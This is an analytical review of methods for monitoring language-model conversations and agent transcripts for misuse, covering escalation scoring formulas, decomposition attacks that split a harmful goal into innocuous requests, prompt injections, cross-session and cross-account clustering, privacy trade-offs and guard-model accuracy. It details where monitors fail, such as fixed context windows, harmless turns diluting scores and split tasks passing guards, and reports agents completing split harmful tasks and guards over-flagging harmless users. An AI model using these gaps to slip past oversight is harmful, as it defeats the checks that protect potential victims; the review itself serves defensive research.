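The paper uses three conversations of four turns each as examples. For comparison, the table also gives the weighted average and the final cumulative sum with k = 0.1.

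| Turn scores | Categories | Weighted average | Cumulative sum | Peak plus accumulation | Result at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.4125 | Allow |
| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.875 | Block |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.95 | Block |

The weighted average would allow all three conversations. The cumulative sum would flag only the last one, because it reaches just 0.5 in the second.

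The new formula also has a ceiling, though a higher one, because the share of matching turns can't exceed 1. If every turn scores 0.5 in one category and no bonus applies, the conversation gets 0.95 whether it has four turns or twenty, while a cumulative sum would keep growing with each turn.

Raising the persistence factor from 0.375 to 0.4 increased recall from 77.4% to 89.8%, while the false-positive rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. This happened because many of the test attacks had the same score and reached the 0.7 threshold together. A conversation in which every turn matches one category with a weight of 0.3 scores 0.3 plus the factor, which is 0.675 at the lower setting and 0.7 at the higher one. Real conversations would probably vary more, so 0.4 is unlikely to be a natural boundary between persistent attackers and everyone else.

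With the factor at 0.45, the formula flagged 534 of 588 attacks, a recall of 90.8%. It also flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 1.20%. All 121 came from 10,000 real conversations in WildChat, including role-play, creative writing and discussions of what AI can do. Another 60 harmless conversations each contained one suspicious sentence among three or four ordinary turns, and none was flagged. This was nearly guaranteed, since one turn in four with a weight of 0.5 gives a score of at most 0.6125.

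The recall figure is much weaker evidence. For 579 of the 588 attacks, the researcher built conversations from WildJailbreak sentences that fit four of the detector's own categories. The test therefore measures how well the formula adds up matches, but not how often real attackers use such phrases. Only 100 of these conversations followed an escalation pattern, and the formula missed 15 of those, partly because harmless opening turns lowered the share of matches.

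The paper also doesn't make clear whether the test data was separate from the tuning data. It describes the 10,654 conversations as a 20% holdout, but that number is the total of all the data sets it lists. The chart of the tuning runs gives the same numbers of attacks and harmless conversations as the test.

Recall was 0% on two other collections, whose attacks used innocuous language. The man looking for his former partner would go undetected for the same reason. None of his four questions contains a listed phrase, so every term in the formula is zero, which makes his score zero.

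### Detectors that read meaning

A language model can judge what a message means even if it contains no suspicious phrase. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, use one to make up to three judgements at each turn. It rates the current message from 1 to 5 for risk, judges whether the conversation so far shows malicious intent, and in riskier or later turns judges whether the reply could help someone cause harm. The system combines the rating, R, with the other two judgements from the previous turn:

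F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × √(αh² + βr²)

Here h is a fixed amount if the model judged the history unsafe, and 0 otherwise. r is defined the same way for the last reply, and α and β are weights. The factor in front of the square root falls from 1 for a message rated 1 to 0 for a message rated 5, so earlier turns matter most when the current message looks mild.

The system answers normally if F is at most 2.0, answers with safety restrictions up to 3.5, and refuses above that. This example uses a message rated 2, with invented values of 1.5 for each warning and 1 for each weight. With a clean history, F is 2.0 and the system answers normally. If the history was unsafe, F for the same message is 2 + 0.75 × 1.5, or about 3.1, and the system restricts its answer. If the last reply was also potentially harmful, F is about 3.6 and the system refuses.

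F also receives a penalty when it has risen over three turns. As written, the formula counts three equal scores as a rise, so even a steady, harmless conversation would get the penalty. After one refusal, the system refuses every later message in the conversation without evaluating it.

Ma and colleagues tested the system on two small open models against two automated attack methods. It reduced the share of successful attacks from 73–100% to 0.2–4.0%. In one test, the full system let through 1.6% of attacks, compared with 26.1% when it did not judge the conversation history. The opening message triggered a refusal in only 18% of attacks on one model and 29% on the other, so most attacks became detectable at the second turn or later.

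The order of the messages mattered much less than their content. When the team shuffled the history before the model judged it, the rate of successful attacks rose only from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other. The model's judgement of the history may therefore depend more on recurring sensitive subjects than on rising risk.

The drawbacks are harder to judge. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, refusals rose from 9.6% to 12.4% for one model and from 16.0% to 18.8% for the other. But XSTest uses single prompts, so it can't measure how much users are affected when the system makes one mistake and then refuses the rest of the conversation. Refusing the rest of the conversation did help against attackers, since removing that rule raised successful attacks from 1.6% to 5.2%. The system also took 15 to 22 seconds to judge each turn on one graphics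 card, which is too slow to run before every reply in a live chat.

A smaller trained model can be faster. Hu and colleagues at Zscaler, a security company, built their detector as a hierarchical transformer, which processes a conversation at two levels. The lower level converts each message separately into an embedding. The upper level compares these embeddings and can also use individual words from the messages. In this study, each message from the user or the model counts as one turn.

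The two levels reduce computation because a transformer normally compares every token with every other. Reading 24 turns of 256 tokens all at once requires 6,144², or about 37.7 million, comparisons per layer. Reading the turns separately requires 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, and the upper level adds relatively few.

On 14,038 test conversations, 42% of them attacks, the detector caught 92.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the other conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, a general model that received the full conversation, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. The comparison favours the detector because it was trained on 98,626 conversations drawn partly from the same collections as the test conversations. The team removed conversations that overlapped with the training data, but similar styles and types of attack remained. Some of the test conversations were synthetic.

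The detector reads only the most recent 24 turns, or about 12 messages from each side, so it can miss earlier signs of harm in very long conversations. By turn 101 of the conversations Salmani and Lewis studied, its input would no longer include the openly harmful first request, and many of the user's remaining messages could look harmless.

A recurrent network keeps a memory instead of rereading earlier messages. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, describe one that blends its old memory with information from each new message:

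new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × new information

The network calculates z for each part of its memory. If z is 0.2, for example, that part keeps 80% of its old value. The detector reached an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for two widely used guard models, and ran in less than 20 milliseconds.

The test set contained 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations. The attacks had a median of 7 turns and the harmless conversations 4, so a detector that flagged conversations only for their length would do better than chance. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme case in another data set, CoSafe. Every gradual attack there had three user messages and every direct attack, used for comparison, had one, so counting messages gave an AUC of 1.

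They therefore built a test set in which every conversation had eight user messages. They first tried a weighted sum of three hand-designed signals: distance from the original topic, the amount of sensitive information disclosed, and a decline in refusals. This had an AUC of 0.598, barely better than guessing. A small network trained on the sequence of signals and a few other features reached 0.993. GPT-4o-mini, given the whole transcript, reached 1.000.

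The weighted sum did well on two of the three types of attack but failed on the third, in which the user collects information about a person. Its disclosure signal relied on recognising names and places. Harmless conversations about figures such as Marie Curie contained more of these than attacks on fictional people, so the signal ranked them above the attacks. GPT-4o-mini scored perfectly, but templates generated the conversations and may have made the attacks easy to recognise. On attacks written by people, the small network's AUC fell to 0.919. Qwen3Guard reached 0.997 on the same conversations, while a small version of Llama Guard 3 reached 0.695.

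Guard models can also read a shortened history. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) trained three guards on full conversations and on lists containing only the user's messages. The lists reduced the average input for Qwen3Guard from 3,231 tokens to 173. With a dash before each message, Qwen3Guard's recall rose from 54.9% to 93.8%, but LlamaGuard's fell from 75.1% to 24.1%. With numbers instead of dashes, Qwen3Guard's recall was 33.6%. The messages were the same, so the format caused this gap. An operator would have to test its own guard and format together before relying on a shortened history.

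### Errors over many turns

A system that acts whenever any turn is flagged gives a long conversation many chances to cause a false alarm. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent. A harmless turn passes with a probability of 0.99, so all 20 turns of a conversation pass with a probability of 0.99^20, or about 0.82. About 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations therefore get at least one false flag. In general, with a false-positive rate f per turn and n turns, the rate per conversation is:

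1 − (1 − f)^n

To keep the rate at 1% for conversations of 20 turns, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.05% of turns.

Real errors are not independent. A nurse who asks about overdoses may be flagged repeatedly, while someone planning a holiday never is. If the same 1% of users were flagged at every turn and nobody else was, only 1% of conversations would be affected. However the errors are related, the rate can't exceed 20% (20 turns times 1%). The 18% is therefore close to the worst case, and the real figure could be much lower.

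Qiu and Li (2026) measured the errors of an any-turn rule in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*. Their detector turns a text into an embedding and compares the embedding's distances from typical harmful and harmless examples. They replayed 896 conversations one user message at a time and counted a conversation as flagged if any step crossed the threshold. The detector received only the current message in one run and all the user's messages so far in the other. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

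| Text scored at each step | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Current message | 168 of 328 (51.22%) | 36 of 568 (6.34%) |
| All user messages so far | 72 of 328 (21.95%) | 24 of 568 (4.23%) |

Scoring the accumulated messages together reduced both false positives and false negatives, which moving the threshold can't do. One likely reason is that the researchers had chosen the threshold using complete requests. A single message in these conversations was often only a fragment of a request, but the accumulated messages increasingly resembled a complete one.

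Even with history, the detector flagged more than a fifth of harmless conversations. Nearly half of these conversations deliberately contained harmful vocabulary, so the rate in ordinary traffic would probably be lower. The attacks also spread encoded instructions over several messages instead of becoming gradually riskier, so the experiment is better evidence that history helps a detector interpret fragments than that it helps detect escalation.

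History didn't help every method. Qiu and Li also tested a conventional classifier on the same embeddings, and it flagged every conversation with or without history, so its accuracy of 63.39% was the share of harmful conversations in the test.

Errors also compound when a system applies several checks to the same message. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, has seven layers of defence. It uses error rates estimated from published research to calculate that the layers would block 7.8% of legitimate queries if their errors were independent and any one layer could block a query. The design reduces the estimate to about 2.6%, partly by letting a flag from one layer raise a running risk score instead of blocking the query.

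A running score can wrongly flag long, legitimate conversations. *CivicShield* notes that someone working out which benefits they can claim may touch on several sensitive subjects over 15 or more turns. If each turn scored 0.15, a cumulative sum with an allowance of 0.1 would grow by 0.05 a turn and reach 0.7 at the fourteenth. The operator could estimate the allowance from ordinary benefits conversations. If that raised it to 0.15, this person's score would stay at zero, but the user who scored 0.3 at every turn would pass the threshold at the fifth turn instead of the fourth.

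## Can scoring catch a harmful goal when every step or account looks harmless?

Methods for scoring escalation need at least a few turns that look slightly worse than usual. The man looking for his former partner gives them almost nothing to add up, because all four of his questions are ordinary. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* defines this kind of decomposition with two conditions. The sender splits a harmful goal h into requests q_1 to q_k so that

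q_1 ∪ … ∪ q_k ⊨ h, but q_i ⊭ h for every i

The symbol ⊨ means "is enough to achieve", and ⊭ means "is not enough to achieve". The requests achieve the goal together, but none of them does alone.

The second condition doesn't guarantee a low score. A request for someone's password may not achieve the whole goal, but a detector could still flag it. The highest single-request score stays low only if every piece is also something honest people often ask for.

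Suppose one user in 10,000 is a stalker, and stalkers are five times as likely as other people to ask each of the man's four questions. One question raises the odds that the sender is a stalker from 1:9,999 to 5:9,999, a probability of about 0.05%. If the questions are independent evidence, all four from the same person multiply the odds by 5⁴, to 625:9,999, a probability of about 6%. The set scores more than 100 times as high as any single question, but about 16 of every 17 people who send it are not stalkers. The real figure would probably be lower than 6% because the questions are not fully independent. Someone who asks about a pastime is likely to ask when people do it, even if they are not a stalker.

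*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) measured how harmless such pieces look to guard models. Its benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks for AI agents that can use databases, messaging and cloud storage. A language model split each task into parts, six on average. Three guard models that saw one part at a time labelled about 97% of the parts benign, and people who checked 150 of the parts mostly agreed. Because tasks averaged six parts and about 3% of parts were flagged, at most about 18% of the tasks can contain a flagged part. Six of the seven agents tested refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split ones.

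The 97% is partly due to the team building the tasks to split into harmless parts. Real senders may split their goals less cleanly. Nearly half of the tasks involve tampering with audit records or financial crime, so the results are weaker evidence about other harms.

### Reading the whole conversation

An Oxford team released the *Unified Misuse Monitoring* benchmark in October 2026 to test whether monitors can detect a split goal from a longer record. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of an AI agent working for a user:

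- 1,165 transcripts of multi-step tasks, half of them harmful
- 582 harmful transcripts with unrelated harmless requests mixed in
- 1,644 copies of harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses partway through
- 2,828 transcripts with a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email

The team tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen use a general model that follows written instructions to rate suspicion from 1 to 10 as the transcript unfolds, and three use guard models. Each monitor could flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. The table shows results for four configurations that use Gemma 4, an open model from Google. "Split goals" are the harmful tasks, both with and without harmless requests mixed in.

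| What the monitor rates | AUC, split goals | Recall, split goals | First flag in harm window, split goals | AUC, injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, read alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 |
| The agent's latest action, with the conversation as context | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 |
| Quotes that a separate step extracts from the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 |

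Reading the whole conversation raised recall from 78.4% to 95.6%. It also raised the AUC on split goals for all nine models that ran both configurations. Mixing in harmless requests lowered recall by only 1 to 5 percentage points with Gemma 4.

The Oxford monitor reads what the agent says and does, while the guards in DecompBench read the requests. This difference could explain why the monitor reached 78.4% recall from single messages when the guards passed nearly every part. An agent that logs in with stolen passwords is doing something recognisably harmful, even if the request that led to it was vague.

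The agent's messages may also have contained extra clues, because the model that wrote them knew the harmful goal. To check this, the team rewrote 50 harmful transcripts without showing that model the goal. The monitor that rates the whole conversation flagged 40 of them, down from 42, so it doesn't seem to depend on such clues. The team didn't repeat this check with the monitor that reads one message at a time.

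Rereading everything at each step takes a lot of compute. In a conversation of 30 equally long messages, a monitor that reads each message once processes 30 messages, while one that rereads the conversation after every message processes 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465.

### When the flag comes

Recall counts a monitor's flag anywhere in the transcript, even after the harm has occurred. The Oxford team therefore also measured whether the first flag falls inside a "harm window", which runs from when the agent first commits to a harmful action to when it carries out the overall goal.

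In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It commits to passing on stolen data at message 67 and does so at message 68. The window for a first flag runs from message 25 to message 68, so a first flag at message 14 is too early and one at message 71 is too late. This window is unusually long; the median for split goals is 10 messages.

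The best monitor on this measure, which rates extracted quotes, raised its first flag inside the window in 49.5% of harmful cases. That figure is optimistic because the team chose the threshold after seeing the results. With a threshold fixed in advance on separate harmless transcripts, the first flag came inside the window in 37.8% of harmful cases, before it in 52.0% and after it in 1.9%. The monitor never flagged the other 8.3%.

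The team examined 21 early flags from three monitors and found that 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for someone's login details, which the labelling rules deliberately exclude from the window. Two more fell on steps that were already harmful but had been labelled late, and only one was a plain mistake. An early flag on a phishing draft is probably welcome to an operator that sends flags to a reviewer, but it is a bigger problem for one that blocks automatically, because some people who prepare something harmful never go through with it.

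The whole-conversation monitor's 16.6% is also partly due to how flags are scored. The monitor often flags the user's request one message before the agent acts on it, which counts as too early. When the team counted only its scores on the agent's messages, the figure rose to 41.0%.

The start of each window is uncertain. Claude Opus 5 chose the opening message, and a second model that labelled 40 of the transcripts chose the same message in only 27.

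### Judging actions instead of content

The largest difference in the table is on prompt injections. The monitor that rates the intent of the conversation has an AUC of 0.521, barely better than guessing, while the one that rates the agent's latest action has 0.985. Both receive the full conversation up to that point.

The difference arises because every injection transcript contains the malicious instruction, even the harmless ones, in which the agent ignores it and finishes the user's task. Only the agent's behaviour separates harmful transcripts from harmless ones. A monitor that rates content finds the same alarming text in both, and it gave 63% of the harmless transcripts the maximum score of 10. With split goals, a harmful conversation usually contains both suspicious requests and harmful actions, so rating either one works. Changing the focus from content to actions lowered AUC by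 only 0.008 there.

A second comparison used two versions of another prompt, one about the goal behind the requests and one about the agent's action. Focusing on the action raised the AUC on injections from 0.511 to 0.852 with Gemma 4, and from 0.617 to 0.987 with Qwen3.6. Guard models also did worse on injections. Llama Guard 4's AUC was 0.913 on split goals without added harmless requests but 0.803 on injections, and Qwen3Guard's fell from 0.897 to 0.634. Their policies list harmful subjects, but no category covers an agent that obeys an instruction its user never gave.

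When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts on most models because of the steps before the refusal. The monitor that rates the whole conversation did worse, flagging 82% to 99% on the nine models with a usable threshold. It usually gave the refusal itself 8 or 9 out of 10, apparently because refusing to help with fraud confirms that the conversation was about fraud.

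The team counts these flags as false positives because the agent does no harm. The flags waste reviewers' time when an operator wants to stop harmful actions, but some might help an operator find malicious accounts, since the user may still have meant harm.

All of these results come from synthetic data, in which one Gemma model wrote every agent message and simulated every tool's output. The 10% limit on false positives is also generous. At 2%, five of the six pairings of a main Gemma monitor with a threat type had no usable threshold, because too many harmless transcripts shared the highest scores. The benchmark shows that context helps a monitor rank conversations, but not that the monitor is ready for live traffic.

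### Linking separate conversations

If the man opens a new conversation for each question, a monitor that reads whole conversations sees only one question at a time. Giving a judge the full history did not improve detection in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), which tested 26 attacks spread over many sessions. A judge that read each session separately caught 14, and one that read the full log caught 13.

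They caught different attacks, though. The judge that read the full log caught 5 of the 12 attacks that the separate checks missed, but it missed 6 that they caught. The logs covered 20 to 40 sessions, and the warning signs were easier to overlook among so much ordinary text. Running both judges would have caught 19 of the 26 attacks, but it would also have raised both sets of false alarms.

*Magnet* proposes keeping a checklist instead of rereading the history. Experts list the components of each kind of attack in advance. After every session, the system records in the user's inventory any components that the model's answers and actions supplied. It flags the user once the inventory contains a set fraction of any attack's components. If an attack has five components and the fraction is 60%, the third one triggers a flag.

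Each component counts once, so harmless sessions don't dilute this score and repeated requests don't inflate it. But the inventory never shrinks, so a security engineer who has used the service for years could collect most of a list's components through unrelated jobs. The experts also have to think of the attack beforehand. The design links sessions by user ID, so it doesn't cover a person who uses several accounts.

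### Clustering weak signals across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, May 2026) describes a monitor that looks for cyberattacks whose parts come from different accounts. It links requests by similarity instead of identity. A language model first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1, using the conversation so far. The system then converts that conversation into an embedding and compares it with the centres of existing clusters of similar conversations from all users. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.

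For each cluster, the system stores the centre and a list of earlier suspicious conversations with their scores. It removes duplicates and sorts the list by score. Comparing a request with the centres takes far less computation than comparing it with every past conversation, and storage grows in proportion to the number of clusters.

Most requests go no further. The system calls a language model to read the collected evidence if the current request looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to refuse outright. It also does so if the k highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold and enough of them are individually above a minimum. For example, with k = 5 and a threshold of 2, five conversations that each score 0.45 total 2.25 and trigger a review, though none would stand out alone. The model then decides whether to allow or refuse the current request.

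The team used GPT-4.1 mini both to score requests and to review clusters, so the improvement came from better evidence, not a stronger model. The table compares the clustering monitor with one that reads a single conversation at a time. A false positive is a harmless conversation in which the monitor refuses a request.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
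|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Clustering also caught attacks about 30% earlier. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, a more sensitive setting reduced the time to detection from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. Part of that gain comes from catching more attacks (85.0% compared with 68.3%), because the measure counts a missed attack at its full length. This setting also refused requests in 4.3% of harmless conversations. The single-conversation monitor would have needed to refuse requests in 9.0% of them to catch as many attacks.

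For about 99% of requests, the delay was close to the ordinary monitor's, because only the rest had to wait for a cluster review.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. This is probably because each cluster then contains more harmless conversations. If 1% of the harmless conversations in a cluster score 0.45 or more, a cluster with 100 harmless conversations has about one that scores this high. A cluster with 1,000 has about ten, which is enough to trigger a review when there is no attack. The operator then has to raise the threshold, and the five fragments in the earlier example no longer reach it.

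The table shows more clearly that recall fell than that the lead narrowed, because the two traffic levels have different false-positive rates. Both levels are also far from those of a large public service. At 100 to 1, about 1% of conversations are harmful, and the share on a real service is probably much smaller.

Six testers spent two months looking for weaknesses in successive versions of the monitor. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous conversations stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The team responded by checking several related clusters at once and keeping only the strongest evidence. The testers also found, unexpectedly, that the monitor caught some people trying to get round safeguards even when they changed accounts, because such people tend to reuse variants of the same prompt.

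Honest people can also look coordinated. The study's harmful tasks were security exercises, which the test policy treated as forbidden. On a real service, a class of students might work on the same exercise from 30 accounts and send similar, moderately suspicious requests. The study's harmless traffic came mainly from coding and web tasks, so the reported false-positive rate is weak evidence of how often the monitor would stop such a class.

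Clustering wouldn't help with the man's questions either, because they cover towns, a pastime and a friendly note, and would probably fall into different clusters. To find him, a detector has to link the questions through his account. It can find an attack spread over many accounts only if the parts resemble one another.

### The privacy cost of linking users

Every linking method requires the operator to keep data about people who have done nothing wrong. A *Magnet* inventory could store only yes-or-no entries, not text, but the system must analyse every session to fill it in. Clustering is more intrusive because the reviewing model needs the conversations themselves, and it may reread a person's conversation because strangers wrote something similar.

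According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, Anthropic predicted in its risk report that customers used to having nothing stored would dislike its 30-day rule, and that the rule could hurt its business if competitors didn't follow.

The objections are partly practical. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, companies explain that if a new firm held their data, they would have to notify their own customers and update contracts. Some also handle privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, which only certain people may see.

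The rule also applies when customers reach the models through another company. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon's cloud service keeps all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what a classifier flags. Eligible customers are exempt until December 31, 2026. AWS doesn't share the stored text with the companies that make the models. This limits who can read it, but it also prevents Anthropic from using it to link a user on Amazon's service to the same user elsewhere.

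Anthropic's planned alternative lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. This should work well against stolen credentials or a dishonest employee, because the customer wants to find them. It is weaker if the customer organisation itself is behind the misuse.

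OpenAI's version avoids that weakness because the company can act on the alerts it receives. But its staff can't check an alert for mistakes unless the customer chooses to share the text. OpenAI's preview gives no accuracy figures. In their announcements, neither company says whether its system can compare one customer's traffic with another's, which an operator must do to catch an attack spread across customers.

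In Brown and colleagues' test, which had 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, clustering caught about 11 more attacks in every 100 than the ordinary monitor at the same false-positive rate. That gain could justify storing and comparing conversations about serious cyberattacks, where one missed case can harm many people and the system can store only suspicious requests. The justification is much weaker in the man's case, because an operator would have to analyse everyone's questions about towns and pastimes to find him and, under the odds assumed earlier, would still flag about 16 innocent people for every stalker.

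## How accurate are the scores, and what do errors cost ordinary users?

Most of a detector's flags can be wrong even when its error rates look low. The peak-plus-accumulation formula for escalation caught 90.8% of attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless conversations. Suppose an operator runs a detector with those rates on 100,000 conversations, 100 of which are attacks. It would flag about 91 attacks and 1,199 harmless conversations. Its precision would be 91 out of 1,290, or about 7%, so a reviewer would read about 13 harmless conversations for every attack found.

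With a base rate b, recall R and false-positive rate F, the general formula is:

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

The table applies it to the same detector at four base rates.

| Attacks per 100,000 conversations | Attacks flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 45,400 | 600 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 908 | 1,188 | 43% |
| 100 | 91 | 1,199 | 7% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,200 | 0.8% |

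Better recall would barely improve precision. If a detector caught all 100 attacks with the same number of false alarms, only 7.7% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1.2% to about 0.09%.

Published precision figures usually come from test sets in which harm is common. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) gives its developer's figures for a small prompt guard: 91.8% precision, 90.5% recall and a false-positive rate of 4.3%. These figures imply that about 35% of the test prompts were harmful. If only one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, precision would be about 2%.

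Real base rates depend on what the operator is looking for. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers labelled 2.7% of a random sample of posts from the social network Bluesky as unsafe. About 7% of the user queries in the test portion of ToxicChat are toxic. Attempts at serious misuse are probably far less common than rude or hateful language, so an operator looking for them should expect a much lower base rate.

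The Bluesky researchers also labelled posts that the network's own moderation system, a mix of people and software, had already acted on. They judged 83.7% of these unsafe and the rest, about one in six, harmless.

At a false-positive rate of 1.2%, someone who has one harmless conversation a day would be flagged about four times a year on average. They lose some privacy if a reviewer opens a silently flagged conversation, and they get no answer if the system blocks it automatically.

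### General models against specialised detectors

In 2025, Mariaccia and colleagues compared five specialised detectors with six general models. Their test, BELLS, has 990 directly worded prompts (a third benign, a third borderline and a third harmful) and more than 5,000 adversarial ones. The general models received only a short instruction to print 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one.

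The paper's main table seems to have its two detection columns swapped. The column headed "adversarial" closely matches the averages from another table, which lists detection rates for direct requests by type of harm. The figures below correct for this.

| Detector | Direct harmful prompts caught | Adversarial harmful prompts caught | Benign direct prompts flagged | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
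| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

All six general models scored higher than all five specialised products, but the weakest general model beat the best product, NeMo, by only a tiny margin. NeMo was also a general model (GPT-3.5) with a more elaborate prompt. GPT-4 had an advantage because it had assigned the first round of labels, although people reviewed the borderline and harmful cases.

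The BELLS score is a weighted average:

score = ¼ × adversarial recall + ¼ × direct recall + ½ × (1 − false-positive rate)

A detector that never flags anything scores 0.5, which is how LLM Guard reached 0.700 while missing nearly every direct request. Its false-positive rate of zero was measured only on plainly worded prompts. The score leaves out harmless prompts with adversarial wording, on which LLM Guard and Prompt Guard did badly.

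Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models answer prompts they classify as harmful. Claude 3.7 did so for up to 30% of such prompts and Mistral Large for more than half. Having the model classify each prompt before answering could have stopped many of these responses, but with Mistral Large it would also have blocked about one in ten benign prompts.

General models still outperform guard models in several 2026 comparisons, especially on records of agents at work. In *StepGuard* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified whole records with 83.0% average accuracy across three test sets, compared with 54.7% for Qwen3Guard and 46.5% for Llama Guard 3. In *SafePro* (2026), which tests agents on professional tasks, gpt-oss-safeguard recognised 50.5% of the unsafe instructions and Qwen3Guard 10.9%, while general models acting as judges did much better. Developers train most guard models on chat messages, and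 an instruction to alter a company's accounts may look nothing like a harmful chat message.

Part of this lead comes from flagging more content overall, including safe content. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) includes a test on records from a coding agent. Qwen3.5, a large general model, caught 79% of the unsafe records, and Llama Guard 4 caught 34%. But the published figures imply that Qwen3.5 also flagged about 26% of the safe records, compared with about 5% for Llama Guard 4. It is hard to tell how much better Qwen3.5 separates unsafe records from safe ones without recall figures for both models at the same false-positive rate.

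Small general models can also be very poor detectors. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a range of models on the same 1,398 items, about half of them harmful. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo 2 7B flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones. GPT-4.1 mini was more balanced, flagging 6% of the harmless items and missing 25% of the harmful ones. On these items, the dedicated guards flagged fewer harmless items than the general models, but several missed more of the harms that their documentation doesn't cover.

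The choice of general model matters for adversarial prompts too. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), 19 models rated the risk of 49 such prompts from 0 to 1. The weakest, a small Gemini 2.5 model, detected 49% of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 detected 96%. The 2025 result therefore holds for strong general models, but an operator that picks a cheap one may do worse than with a guard.

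### How guard models compare

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons by number of texts. It tested 14 open guards on 79,331 texts, 54.7% of them labelled harmful, and ranked the guards by recall. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures, but one of its charts gives higher rates for every guard listed except Qwen3Guard.

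| Guard | Recall | Harmless texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as harmful | 84.0% | 46% | 68.8% |
| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 31% | 74.9% |
| WildGuard | 73.8% | 33% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as harmless | 46.8% | 7% | 89.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45.5% | 12% | 82.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 11% | 78.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 24.9% | 7% | 80.7% |

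Harsh and colleagues recommend Qwen3Guard for its high recall and say that guards that flag few texts are dangerous, because a miss is worse than a false alarm. That reasoning is hard to accept for a guard that flags nearly half of the harmless texts, at least if flagged texts are blocked. The ranking also depends on how testers treat Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial". Counting those texts as harmless would move it from first place to tenth.

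It is fairer to compare rows with similar false-positive rates. When both rates were about 7%, Qwen3Guard caught 46.8% of the harmful texts and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 24.9%. Qwen3Guard is therefore the better detector on this data, even at a strict setting.

The 46% is a poor estimate of how often the guard would flag ordinary chatbot users. Every harmless text came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text that a toxicity classifier had scored from 0 to 1. Texts that scored above 0.5 counted as harmful and the rest as harmless, so the harmless group includes many that scored just below the cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered Qwen3Guard's precision from 97% to 34%, though its verdicts stayed the same.

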